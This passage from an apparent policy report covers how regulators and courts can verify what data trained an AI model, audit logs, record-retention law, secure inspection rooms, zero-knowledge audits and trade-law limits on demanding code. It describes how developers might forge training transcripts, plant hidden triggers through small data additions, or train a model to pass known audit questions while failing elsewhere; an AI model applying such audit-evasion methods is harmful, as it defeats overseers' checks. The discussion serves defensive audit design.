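To check whether the listed data produced the model, a reviewer has to connect the data to the weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early scheme for doing this, meant for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs and may not trust each other. AI chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a "training transcript" containing the data in the order used, the settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals (checkpoints).

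An inspector would choose two neighbouring checkpoints, load the first, train on the listed data and see whether the result came close to the second. The two wouldn't match exactly, because small differences in how chips do arithmetic build up. The check would run on isolated computers that both sides trust, to protect the developer's secrets. Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved problems, and one of the hardest was stopping a developer from forging the transcript.

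A forger could choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or make up data that push the weights toward it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to make both much harder by deriving the random seed from the dataset's fingerprints. The seed then determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document changes the starting weights and the order unpredictably, so a forger can't design the data around an order known in advance.

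Choi and colleagues call any procedure that convinces a checker which data produced a model a "proof of training data". They noticed that language models predict the data they were just trained on better than data from earlier in training. A checker can therefore compare how well each checkpoint predicts the data the developer listed just before it with how well it predicts data the developer held back. If the developer skipped the listed data, the expected improvement is missing. They tested this mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. If a checker sampled 1% of the data at each checkpoint, their new tests would take about 1.3% as much computation as the training.

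This works less well for data that the developer added secretly, because the checker doesn't know to look for it. Rerunning a segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints, can reveal the addition, but the checker has to pick the right segment. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues mixed 5% undeclared computer code into a single segment, and the rerun ended up measurably far from the reported weights. They say their method can't yet detect small additions, such as those that infringe copyright or plant a hidden trigger in the model.

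It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own data during training, so there is no finished dataset to fingerprint at the start. This limitation matters more now than it did in 2023. For example, METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour.

### How many segments to check

If a developer altered 1% of the segments in a long training run, a reviewer who reran 300 random segments would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one altered segment. In a run of 10,000 segments, this would take about 3% of the original computation.

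The developer must submit the fingerprints of every checkpoint before it learns which segments the reviewer has chosen. Otherwise it could repair those 300 segments and leave the rest. The calculation also assumes that rerunning an altered segment always reveals the change.

Rare changes are much harder to find. If the developer altered only 0.1% of the segments, the same 300 reruns would have a 26% chance of finding one. If the developer put all its undeclared data into one segment out of 10,000, the chance would be 3%. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a developer that lied about a substantial part of its training, but it would probably miss a single planted file.

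### The cost of keeping checkpoints

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so a hundred copies take up 200 terabytes. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping them costs $48,000 a year, far less than training the model. Published estimates put the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B, a model less than half that size, at $60 million to $120 million.

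But 100 checkpoints aren't enough for the sampling described above. With 100 segments, 1% is one segment, and a reviewer would have to rerun 95 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Saving 10,000 checkpoints would take 20,000 terabytes and cost $4.8 million a year at the same price. To restart training exactly, the developer also has to save the running averages that its training method keeps for each weight, which can triple the space or more.

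A developer can store less by saving a fingerprint of every training step but full copies of the weights from only a few, then recomputing the missing weights on request. This requires training to be exactly repeatable, which it normally isn't. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that making it repeatable slows training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips.

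Another suggestion is to keep the weights from only the most recent steps. For Llama 3.1 405B, the weights from 100 steps would take up 81 terabytes. This approach suits an overseer who asks questions during training. For a court expert who arrives two years later, the developer would also have to keep occasional permanent checkpoints and everything needed to replay the training from them.

### Newer checks

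*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that checks training while it runs instead of afterwards. The software records every update to the model, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after, and replays a random 1% of the updates. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. The record can show that the developer used a particular document or that it didn't. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed the latter as a research problem.

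Much as in the earlier example, a single dishonest update has a 99% chance of escaping the replay, but the chance that 300 all escape is only 5%. The weak point is the part of the checking software that runs on the developer's own machines, in a disguised form that Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't alter or imitate. That may be good enough for a research competition, but a regulator facing a rich company with skilled engineers would want stronger protection.

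Checking can also take longer than training the model again. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a method that takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long for models with only hundreds of thousands of parameters, because the checker first does a complete training run for comparison.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the developer's machines. They let a company show, without revealing the data or the weights, that it carried out a calculation correctly. Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is very slow. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving a single step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving one day of training would take the same hardware almost three years.

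A developer can avoid most of that work by proving only how well its finished model performs. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first commits to the finished weights. The auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the committed model scores on it. The main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The work of proving doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. An overseer could use this method to confirm a test result for a frozen version, but it reveals nothing about which data the developer used.

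Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove randomly chosen steps of a full-scale training run. An auditor's device would also record the traffic between the developer's computers, to make it harder to invent a run. They estimate that the scheme would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about three years away. The scheme doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, or models that use only some of their weights for each word, as many leading models now do.

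No one can yet prove which data went into a frontier model, but a reviewer in 2029 may have better methods. That is a reason to keep the records, including the checkpoints, because those methods will be of no use if the developer has deleted them.

### Audit logs

An audit log is a running list of events, such as who changed a setting and when. A company can make the log hard to rewrite by including in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, which is a short code computed from its contents. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The company could still rebuild the entire chain without detection, unless it regularly gives the latest fingerprint to someone else.

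*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning. The log records each action the system takes in its simulated environment, what happens next, and each change to the weights. A reviewer can replay the actions to check that the environment responds as recorded. According to the paper, this check doesn't certify the original training process or show that the system behaves well.

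A secure log is also of little use if it leaves out what the reviewer needs. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) studied 85 GitHub projects that had shown some concern for fairness, privacy or similar aims. Their developers logged how accurate their models were, but generally not measures of fairness, privacy or explainability. Open-source projects may differ from a bank's internal systems, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers in the wider industry often regard documenting how they created and processed their data as time-consuming and optional.

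### How long companies must keep records

Article 18 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation, quality management records, declaration of conformity, and any decisions by notified bodies for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this one doesn't apply yet.

Providers can delete logs much sooner, because Article 19, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets a minimum of six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that a lender should keep its logs for as long as rejected applicants can sue. Banks and other financial institutions must keep both documents and logs as part of the records that financial law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer. But a provider in another industry could delete the log of a March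 decision by the end of September, long before most lawsuits begin.

The logs required by the EU AI Act's *Article 12* cover a system's use, not its training. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the logs must record at least when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

For general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to keep old versions of their model documentation for ten years after release.

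American state laws on frontier AI focus on safety documents. California's SB 53 lets developers black out sensitive passages in the documents they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further, requiring large developers to keep safety test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as a model was in use and five years afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it along the lines of California's law.

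An authority can also order one company to preserve particular records. On 17 January 2025, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to order X to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommendation algorithms. The order applied until the end of that year, unless the Commission's investigation finished sooner. In January 2026, the Commission extended the order to the end of 2026 and added documents about X's chatbot Grok.

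Such an order lets the Commission secure evidence before it knows which documents it will need, and without taking the code away. But this order covered only changes made after its date. The Commission separately asked X for documents about recent changes, which it could get only if X had already chosen to keep them.

### The gap for training data

The list in Article 18 doesn't include training datasets. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) calls for documentation that describes the data and the training, but reviewers can't search a description for a stolen book or an applicant's record. Market surveillance authorities have a right to full access to the datasets behind high-risk systems, but that right is of little use if the provider deleted the datasets after training. The state laws described above don't require developers to keep training data either.

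Storage costs don't justify this gap for text. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), at about four bytes each, takes 60 terabytes, less than a third of the space needed for the hundred checkpoints. Video takes far more. The law may also require companies to delete personal data, so a duty to keep everything forever wouldn't work.

A more modest duty would be to keep a list of every item in the dataset, with its fingerprint, its source, and the date and reason for any deletion. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes commitments that also cover licences and how the developer processed the data. A list of web addresses isn't enough, because pages change. A newspaper that still has its copy of an article could use the fingerprints to check whether that exact version was on the list, even if the developer no longer had the text. But developers usually strip out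 menus and advertisements before training, and the fingerprint is computed from the text that remains. To get a matching fingerprint, the newspaper would need to run the same cleaning program on its copy, so the developer has to keep that program too.

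## Keeping secrets safe during a review

The records needed for a later review are also worth stealing. A full set for one model includes its code, its weights and much of its training data, and anyone allowed to examine these records could lose or sell them.

### What can leak

The weights are usually the most valuable item, because a thief who takes them gets the finished model and can train away its safeguards. A rival could copy source code, and a hacker could search it for security flaws. Details of how a developer mixed its data or set its training goals could save a competitor months of experiments. Leaked personal data would mainly harm people such as the lender's applicants, who had no say in the review.

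The smaller a secret is, the more easily it can leak. A reviewer who could send out only 1 megabyte a day would need more than 5,000 years to copy a 2-terabyte model, but a clever training method or a security flaw may fit into one sentence that a reviewer can remember. Technical barriers therefore protect weights much better than ideas. To protect ideas, the developer mostly has to rely on the reviewers' honesty and on rules about where they work next.

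### Exposure under each timing

Exposure depends on how many people have access, how long they have it, how much they see and whether copies leave the building.

| | Continuous access | One-off inspection | Review after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One team, with replacements over the years | A few inspectors | Lawyers and experts on each side, sometimes in several lawsuits |
| Time | No end date | Weeks or months | Months or years, but the secrets are older |
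| Amount seen | Potentially everything, including unreleased work | One version | Whatever is relevant to the dispute, often in bulk |
| Copies leaving | Avoidable if the team works on site | Avoidable if inspectors come to the developer | Hard to avoid, because experts have to quote their evidence |

Suppose, for illustration, that each month of access by one person creates a 0.1% chance of a serious leak. Apollo's 24 person-months at OpenAI would create a 2.4% chance, and a bank-style team's 180 person-months a year would create a 16% chance. But regular submissions can also expose very little. For example, a lender can send its regulator a new Merkle root every day without revealing anything about its documents.

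Late reviews tend to spread material more widely. OpenAI noted in a December 2025 filing that a court had ordered it to give the authors suing it the same 20 million ChatGPT conversations it owed the news publishers. A month earlier, OpenAI (2025) had argued that, by the publishers' own account, at most 0.006% of those conversations (1,200) might support their claim. The experts also needed some of the other conversations to work out how common copying was, but perhaps not all of them.

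Secrets can also pass from the overseer to outsiders. When the European Commission accuses an AI provider of breaking the rules, it normally has to let a few named outside lawyers and experts for that provider read the unredacted case file, which may contain other companies' secrets. If one of these lawyers or experts goes to work for the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission, but the rule doesn't forbid the move.

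Secrets can also leak through reviewers' own AI tools, which is a newer risk. Someone who pastes confidential code into a public chatbot has given a copy to another company. A court confidentiality order published by the law firm Nelson Mullins has a section on AI services that may keep what users submit or train on it.

### A locked room with an offline computer

In February 2025, Anthropic and three authors suing it agreed on rules for inspecting its training data and source code. The rules, set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order* (2025), require reviewers to give their names at least three days before their first visit, sign a confidentiality agreement, show photo identification and log their arrival and departure times. Reviewers must leave phones, cameras and drives outside.

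The room has a computer with no internet connection. It comes with the programming language Python and standard packages for statistics, machine learning and text analysis. Reviewers who want another tool must supply it at least five days ahead, and Anthropic can object. They can take notes on a second computer but can't copy code or data into them. To get a copy of a passage, they save it in a folder named "Print Request" with its file path and line numbers. Anthropic then has five business days to produce the copy or object.

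With these tools, a reviewer can search a dataset for a book, look for near-copies, count the documents from one website or follow a filter through the code. But testing a large trained model takes far more computing power than an office machine has. Working in the room is also slow. A reviewer who discovers on a Monday that a search needs another program can't run the search until the following week, and may wait another week for a printout of the result. Such delays are tolerable in a three-year lawsuit but too long for a check before a weekly release.

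The room for OpenAI's training data was similar, and according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), the court in the Times case set the same condition for reviewing ChatGPT's source code. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the number of people further by showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a stricter confidentiality agreement. The rest of the team then has to trust their colleagues' account of that material.

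### When Russia read Western security software

Russian reviews of Western software took place in rooms like these. Before Russia's security agencies approve certain products for sale, they ask to read the source code, officially to check that foreign spies haven't hidden a way in. A Reuters investigation, published in Fortune as *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017), found that Cisco, IBM and SAP had agreed to such requests. One agency's records showed reviews of 13 Western products from 1996 to 2013 and 28 reviews in the three years before the article.

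The companies said they allowed reviews only in secure facilities where nobody could copy or alter the code. Cisco also searched its code for exploitable flaws before letting anyone read it, which is a sensible precaution for any developer expecting a review.

That October, Reuters reported a more alarming case, in Fortune's *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017). Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had let Echelon, a testing company with close ties to the Russian military, read the code of ArcSight, which the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its networks. HPE supervised the review at its own research centre outside Russia and allowed no code to leave. Security experts said a reviewer could still learn of a weakness without taking a copy. Echelon's directors had written in 2014 that it found vulnerabilities in half the software it reviewed. Its president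 said he had to report any vulnerabilities to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission.

HPE accepted this risk partly on other people's behalf. The agency that runs the Pentagon's networks said HPE hadn't told it about the review. A Reuters follow-up, published by The World as *Tech firms let Russia probe software widely used by US government* (2018), found ArcSight in at least seven other US agencies. Russian authorities had also reviewed products from SAP, Symantec and McAfee, which Reuters found in at least eight agencies.

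Nobody Reuters interviewed knew of a hack that resulted from these reviews. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attack looks the same whether the flaw it uses was found in a clean room or some other way. Symantec stopped cooperating in 2016 and accepted that it would do little business in Russia. McAfee made a similar change in 2017 but said there was no evidence that the reviews had caused a security problem, according to Fortune (2017).

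The gambling industry provides firmer evidence of abuse. Ron Harris, who rigged slot machines in Nevada, had access to source code because he worked for the regulator.

For AI, the public accounts of the OpenAI inspections and of the evaluators' visits describe erased search results and disputes over access, but no confirmed leak of code, weights or training data through a review. A company might keep a leak quiet, and there have been few reviews so far. Even if every leak became public, 20 reviews without one would be compatible with a leak rate as high as 14% per review (0.86^20 is about 5%).

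### Remote viewing and third-party custody

With supervised remote viewing, the developer opens the files on its own computer and shares the screen while someone watches the session. A reviewer can ask to see where the lender's program uses postcodes, follow the calculation from one file to the next and have an engineer run a test application. Specialists in several countries can join without travelling. But because reviewers don't control the machine, they can't leave a search running overnight. The developer also can't stop someone photographing the screen at home, though putting each viewer's name across the screen makes a photo easier to trace.

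A developer can also deposit its code with a third party. Software buyers have long used this arrangement, called escrow, to get a supplier's code if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI developer could deposit every release with a custodian, which would hand it to a regulator only after an accident or a court order. No overseer would see the code before then, and the developer couldn't delete the evidence.

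Depositing files with a custodian puts another copy in another building, where thieves can try to steal it for as long as it exists. The custodian can reduce that risk by storing the files encrypted while a court holds the key. The tests a reviewer can run later depend on what the developer deposited, so the custodian should ask for the weights as well as the code, and check that the deposited version runs before accepting it.

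### Questions run on data that stay with the developer

An overseer can often get an answer from the data without seeing the data. The overseer writes a query, such as one that counts approved applicants in each postcode, and the developer runs it and returns the totals. This works well for counts, group comparisons and searches for a known text, but badly for problems nobody thought to ask about, such as a strange batch of records that a person would notice while browsing.

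Totals can still reveal secrets. Suppose the overseer asks how many applicants in a postcode the lender approved, then asks again excluding people aged 43. If only one applicant there is 43, the difference between the two answers reveals that person's result. The lender can largely hide it by adding a small random number to each answer, say between −5 and 5, which barely affects a total of 5,000. But someone could average out this noise by asking the same question many times, so the lender also has to limit the number of questions. Differential privacy is a mathematical method for setting both the noise and the limit.

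The overseer also has to trust that the developer ran the query on the complete data. To test this, the overseer can mix in questions whose answers it already knows, such as how many loans appear in the lender's published accounts.

Brundage and colleagues propose having an AI system read material that is hard to count, such as engineers' messages, and summarize it for the auditors. An auditor with permission to see the originals could check a random sample of the summaries. Without that check, the auditors would be relying on an AI to judge what matters, and the audited company might have built that AI.

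### Sealed computing environments

A sealed environment, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor designed to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. The developer and the overseer first agree on a program. The processor then issues a signed statement containing the fingerprint of the program it has loaded, so both can check that it is the program they agreed on. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, the overseer sends in its encrypted tests, and only the result comes out.

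The overseer can test anything that the agreed program can calculate, including how a model responds to secret questions, but it can't browse the material itself. Someone has to read the program carefully, because a program described as summarising a dataset could print the dataset instead.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which computing in a sealed environment took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary computing. The experiments used fairly small image-recognition models, and an early version of the technology had at most 256 megabytes of protected memory, a limit that newer chips largely remove. The main weakness is that both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer. A flaw in the chip could expose the weights and let someone forge the result.

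Another option, secure multi-party computation, splits the secrets among several computers whose owners must not collude. One cited system needed 30 seconds and gigabytes of traffic to run a single image through a model.

### Zero-knowledge audits

A zero-knowledge audit replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. Scaramuzza and colleagues designed a system for managing such audits, and their example is a bank that must show that its credit scores come from an approved model. With the lender in the bank's place, the audit would have four steps:

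1. The lender converts its model into a long list of additions and multiplications, and fingerprints the result together with the weights.
2. It gives the auditor a key for checking proofs.
3. It runs the model on an application from a set that the regulator has approved, and produces a proof that the fingerprinted model gave this score.
4. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights or the applicant's details.

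For a very simple model with 110 parameters, proving a prediction took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds and checking the proof took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. Making the same prediction without a proof takes about five millionths of a second, so proving it took roughly 100,000 times as long. Each proof took 0.74 seconds for a small neural network with 7,800 parameters and just under 8 seconds for image-recognition models with up to 3.5 million parameters.

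Detecting a two-point gap between two groups takes 20,000 decisions, which the lender could prove in about four hours at 0.74 seconds each. But the proofs apply to a rounded version of the model, and Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that rounding can introduce errors of up to 0.1%, enough to change the result for an applicant right at the cutoff. The proofs also don't show that the lender uses the fingerprinted model on real customers. The lender could show this by issuing a proof with every decision, which is practical for a small loan model but not for a large chatbot.

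Other work covers training as well as individual decisions. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes a way to prove that a model was trained on a committed dataset, without revealing either. It works for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is popular for tables of data such as loan records. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reviews an earlier system, ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then choose what to ask. Proving one training step took 328 seconds for a model with 3.5 million parameters, so proving 10,000 steps would take 38 days.

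Liang and colleagues' method for testing a finished model can also measure how much worse a language model does on one group's text than on another's, and look for signs that the model memorised a particular passage. But its reported proving times add up parts that were measured separately on made-up numbers, and a complete audit may take longer.

### A valid proof of a misleading result

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed how a developer can cheat without breaking the cryptography. A developer who knows the audit questions in advance can construct training data that make a model behave well on those questions and badly elsewhere. One of their models had a provable accuracy above 99% on the audit data but scored below 30% on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published audit schemes they examined were at least partly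 open to this attack.

The remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor chooses test data that the developer has never seen. Liang and colleagues' method follows this order.

A proof can settle only a question that someone has turned into an exact calculation. People must still judge which calculation to use and what to make of the answer.

| Question | What a proof can establish | What people still have to judge |
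|---|---|---|
| Is the lender fair? | The gap in approval rates on a given set of applications | Whether this is the right measure, and whether the lender has a good reason for the gap |
| Does the model use religion? | That the committed model has no such input | Whether postcode serves as a substitute |
| Did the developer copy a book? | Whether an exact text is in the committed dataset | Whether a close paraphrase counts, and whether the use was lawful |
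| Is a chatbot safe to release? | Its score on a given test | Whether the test covers the dangers that matter |

### Who may record the overseer's tests

A developer wants to log what a reviewer does in case of a leak, but the overseer wants to keep its tests private. Luck and colleagues' results suggest how much a developer could gain from knowing the test questions in advance.

The EU favors the overseer by letting the Commission have a provider switch off its logging. Security then depends more on the experts who carry out the review, and the Commission has to assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

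The rules for Anthropic's inspection room instead let the company see some of the reviewers' work but not all of it. Anthropic may watch the reviewers, but only from outside the room and only to prevent copying, and its lawyers shouldn't read the reviewers' electronic notes. The company still learns a good deal from print requests, which identify the exact lines that interested the reviewers, but it doesn't necessarily learn about searches that found nothing.

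A court made a similar distinction in 2024 in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. Lawyers for a group of authors had tested whether ChatGPT could summarise their clients' books, and OpenAI asked for all the prompts. According to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026), the lawyers had to disclose the prompts and answers they relied on in their complaint but could keep the unsuccessful ones private. This protects the lawyers' strategy, but it also lets them withhold results that might help the other side. A regulator should be more open. If 3 tests out of 1,000 found a fault, the developer needs to know about the other 997 to judge how serious the fault is, although the details can wait until the regulator has finished testing.

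If the overseer connects over a network, the review could be recorded in two logs. The developer would keep one showing who connected, when, and how much data left its systems, which is enough to notice someone copying 2 terabytes of weights. The second would be encrypted and would record the overseer's questions and the answers. A court or another neutral party would hold the key and open this log only if there were signs of a leak. The overseer would have to trust the key holder, and the developer might discover a small theft late.

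## Legal limits on demanding code and data

A developer that trusts a secure room for inspecting its code and data can still object that the overseer has no legal right to require one. It can base that objection on trade agreements, the US Constitution, secrecy rules, data protection law or copyright. Few of these laws rule out oversight altogether, but most make standing access harder to justify than a single inspection, and some require companies to delete records that a later review would need.

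### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

In many recent trade agreements, governments promise not to make foreign companies reveal their source code. Technology companies wanted this promise because some governments had demanded software secrets as a condition of doing business. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) observes that those governments haven't signed agreements with such a clause, so the promise mostly binds countries that weren't making these demands.

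The source code clause in the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, limits each country's demands only for software from the other two. If a US company sells a loan model to banks in Canada, the clause limits what a Canadian regulator can demand from that company, but a US regulator can demand the same code without breaching the agreement.

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, which appears in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), forbids countries from requiring access to source code "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of the software. But a regulator or court can make a company preserve its code and hand it over "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. Other agreements set different limits.

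| Agreement | What it bars | Who may still see the code |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Demanding the code of mass-market software as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | No express exception for regulators |
| USMCA | The same for all software, and for algorithms expressed in the code | Regulators and courts, for a specific inspection, investigation or case |
| EU–UK | Any requirement to give access | Courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect users' safety online |
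| UK–Ukraine | Any requirement to give access | Regulators, courts and "designated" assessment bodies, for an inspection, investigation or case |
| EU–India | Demanding code as a condition of import, export, distribution, sale or use | Authorities, for an inspection, investigation or case that serves a legitimate policy aim |

The CPTPP is a trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain. Its text lets a government order a company to change its code to comply with the law, but doesn't expressly let officials read the code first (Open Rights Group, *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*). A regulator that wanted to read it would have to rely on the treaty's general exceptions, which cover aims such as protecting health and public order. The treaty's source code clause also excludes software for critical infrastructure.

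The ban in the EU–UK agreement's title on *Digital Trade* is broader because it isn't limited to conditions for entering the market. The title allows certification procedures to rely on the general exceptions and on a "prudential carve-out" for financial regulation. A British regulator worried that a French company's loan model might bankrupt a bank could probably use the carve-out. The carve-out would fit less well if the regulator were worried about discrimination against borrowers.

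None of these clauses clearly covers model weights or training data. Jones and colleagues warn that "source code" has no settled definition and could be read to include both. That reading seems strained for the USMCA, which defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" and protects it only as expressed in source code. Nobody writes weights as a sequence of steps, and training data such as loan records contains no instructions. A regulator is therefore less likely to breach these clauses by asking for weights and data than by asking for source code.

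### Whether "specific" rules out routine checks

Critics read the USMCA exception narrowly. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) describes it as a limited exception for a specific investigation or proceeding. Jones and colleagues report criticism that it allows access only case by case and rules out checks before release. In *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026), a trade adviser calls the similar exceptions in the EU–India text "reactive by design". On this view, a court's expert may read the code after an accident, but a regulator can't require every developer to submit code in advance. The consumer coalition TACD warned that a German proposal for "always-on" oversight through a live interface might breach such a clause.

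The text also supports a wider reading. It lists inspections and examinations alongside investigations, and regulators carry out both without suspecting anybody, as in scheduled bank examinations. "Specific" may mean only that the regulator has to name the company and the software. On that reading, a Canadian regulator could comply by opening a separate inspection of one named version every year. The regulator could also argue that a demand backed by a fine isn't a condition of sale if the company is already on the market. The company would reply that a rule it must obey to keep selling is a condition of sale.

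The wider reading is convincing for repeated inspections that each have a named target. It is much less convincing for permanent access to everything a developer writes, because "specific" would mean almost nothing. Compulsory code review before release falls between the two. The regulator can name the version, but the company can't sell that version until the regulator has the code, which is the situation the ban describes.

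Trade agreements may also restrict who can inspect the code. The USMCA exception mentions regulators and courts but not private auditors. The UK–Ukraine text adds designated "conformity assessment bodies", but Jones and colleagues complain that it doesn't define them. A law requiring foreign developers to show their code to a private auditor would be easier to challenge than one requiring them to show it to an official, unless the auditor worked on the regulator's behalf.

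No ruling has settled these questions. By October 2026, ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) had found no completed panel report on the agreement's digital chapter. Companies normally can't enforce the clauses themselves, so a government would have to bring a case.

The clauses can still influence laws while legislators are writing them. Jones and colleagues say the EU narrowed its AI Act to fit its trade commitments. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have let notified bodies read source code, while the final Act gives them access to the trained model and its parameters as a last resort. The Commission's trade department commented on the draft. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access*, the Commission withheld some of the related documents because releasing them might weaken its position in trade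 talks, then released more in 2024.

### The US change of position

The United States had promoted these clauses for years, but on 25 October 2023 it withdrew its support for them and its proposals on data flows in e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO). USTR, the US trade representative's office, said that countries needed "enough policy space" to debate their own rules. Congressional leaders and industry protested immediately, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023).

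The final text of the WTO's e-commerce agreement has no source-code clause, according to the journalist Kanth. DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026) records that 66 WTO members adopted a plan on 28 March 2026 to bring the agreement into force among themselves. They hope to do so by mid-2027. The US didn't join. For countries that join, the agreement adds no obstacle to code inspection, but it doesn't remove the source-code clauses in their other treaties.

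The USMCA clause also remains in force despite the change in the US position. On 1 July 2026 the US declined to extend the agreement in its current form. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains that the agreement will now be reviewed every year and will expire on 1 July 2036 unless all three countries extend it. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) lists source code protection among the digital trade chapter's most important commitments, while Public Citizen wants less protection for technology companies. ICPA expects the US to defend the clause and had found no government proposal on weights or training data. The US is collecting comments for the 2027 review until 12 January.

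These agreements are unlikely to stop a court from obtaining code after harm has occurred, since all those in the table except the CPTPP expressly exempt courts. The USMCA and most newer texts probably allow a one-off inspection of a named product, but compulsory review before release could be challenged. Continuous access to a foreign developer's code is the hardest to defend. However, a duty to keep records or lodge a daily Merkle root doesn't require developers to hand over any code. A government could use such a duty to secure evidence and rely on the exception only when it needs to inspect that evidence.

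### Searches of business records in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches of companies' records as well as people's homes. It restricts only the government and those acting for it, so it doesn't stop evaluators from entering OpenAI or Anthropic under a contract.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a rule that made them keep a guest register and show it to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court left in place the duty to keep the register but struck down the duty to show it on demand, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. Police could still issue a simple subpoena without suspecting anyone, and if they feared that an owner would alter the register, they could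 guard it until the demand was reviewed.

The rules are looser for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court allowed the inspection because the state had a substantial interest in stopping car theft, surprise visits were necessary, and the statute told owners what to expect and limited what inspectors could do. Six years earlier, the Court had upheld unannounced mine inspections under a law that required at least four visits a year to every underground mine.

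In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels didn't qualify even though they need licences. Frontier AI developers face fewer rules than any of these businesses, so a court would probably treat them like hotels for now. A bank accepts examination as a condition of its charter, so it would have weaker grounds to object to an inspection than an AI developer would.

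Scheduled reports raise a separate question because they involve no physical entry. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a duty on banks to report large cash transactions. But in 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb and similar services hand over detailed records of their hosts every month, finding that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment because it demanded so much data about so many people without any individual suspicion or prior review. A weekly table of the lender's approval rates resembles the banks' reports, while a copy of every change to its code looks more like what the Airbnb law demanded.

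An overseer investigating after harm has occurred can use a subpoena or a warrant, both of which courts have long accepted. A one-off inspection is also fairly safe legally if the developer can ask a judge to review the demand first, though this makes the inspection less of a surprise. A standing right to inspect a developer's code without a subpoena, as Regulation AT first proposed, is legally doubtful. Congress could make such a right easier to defend by fixing the schedule and scope of inspections in a statute, but companies could then prepare for them.

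### Trade secrets as property

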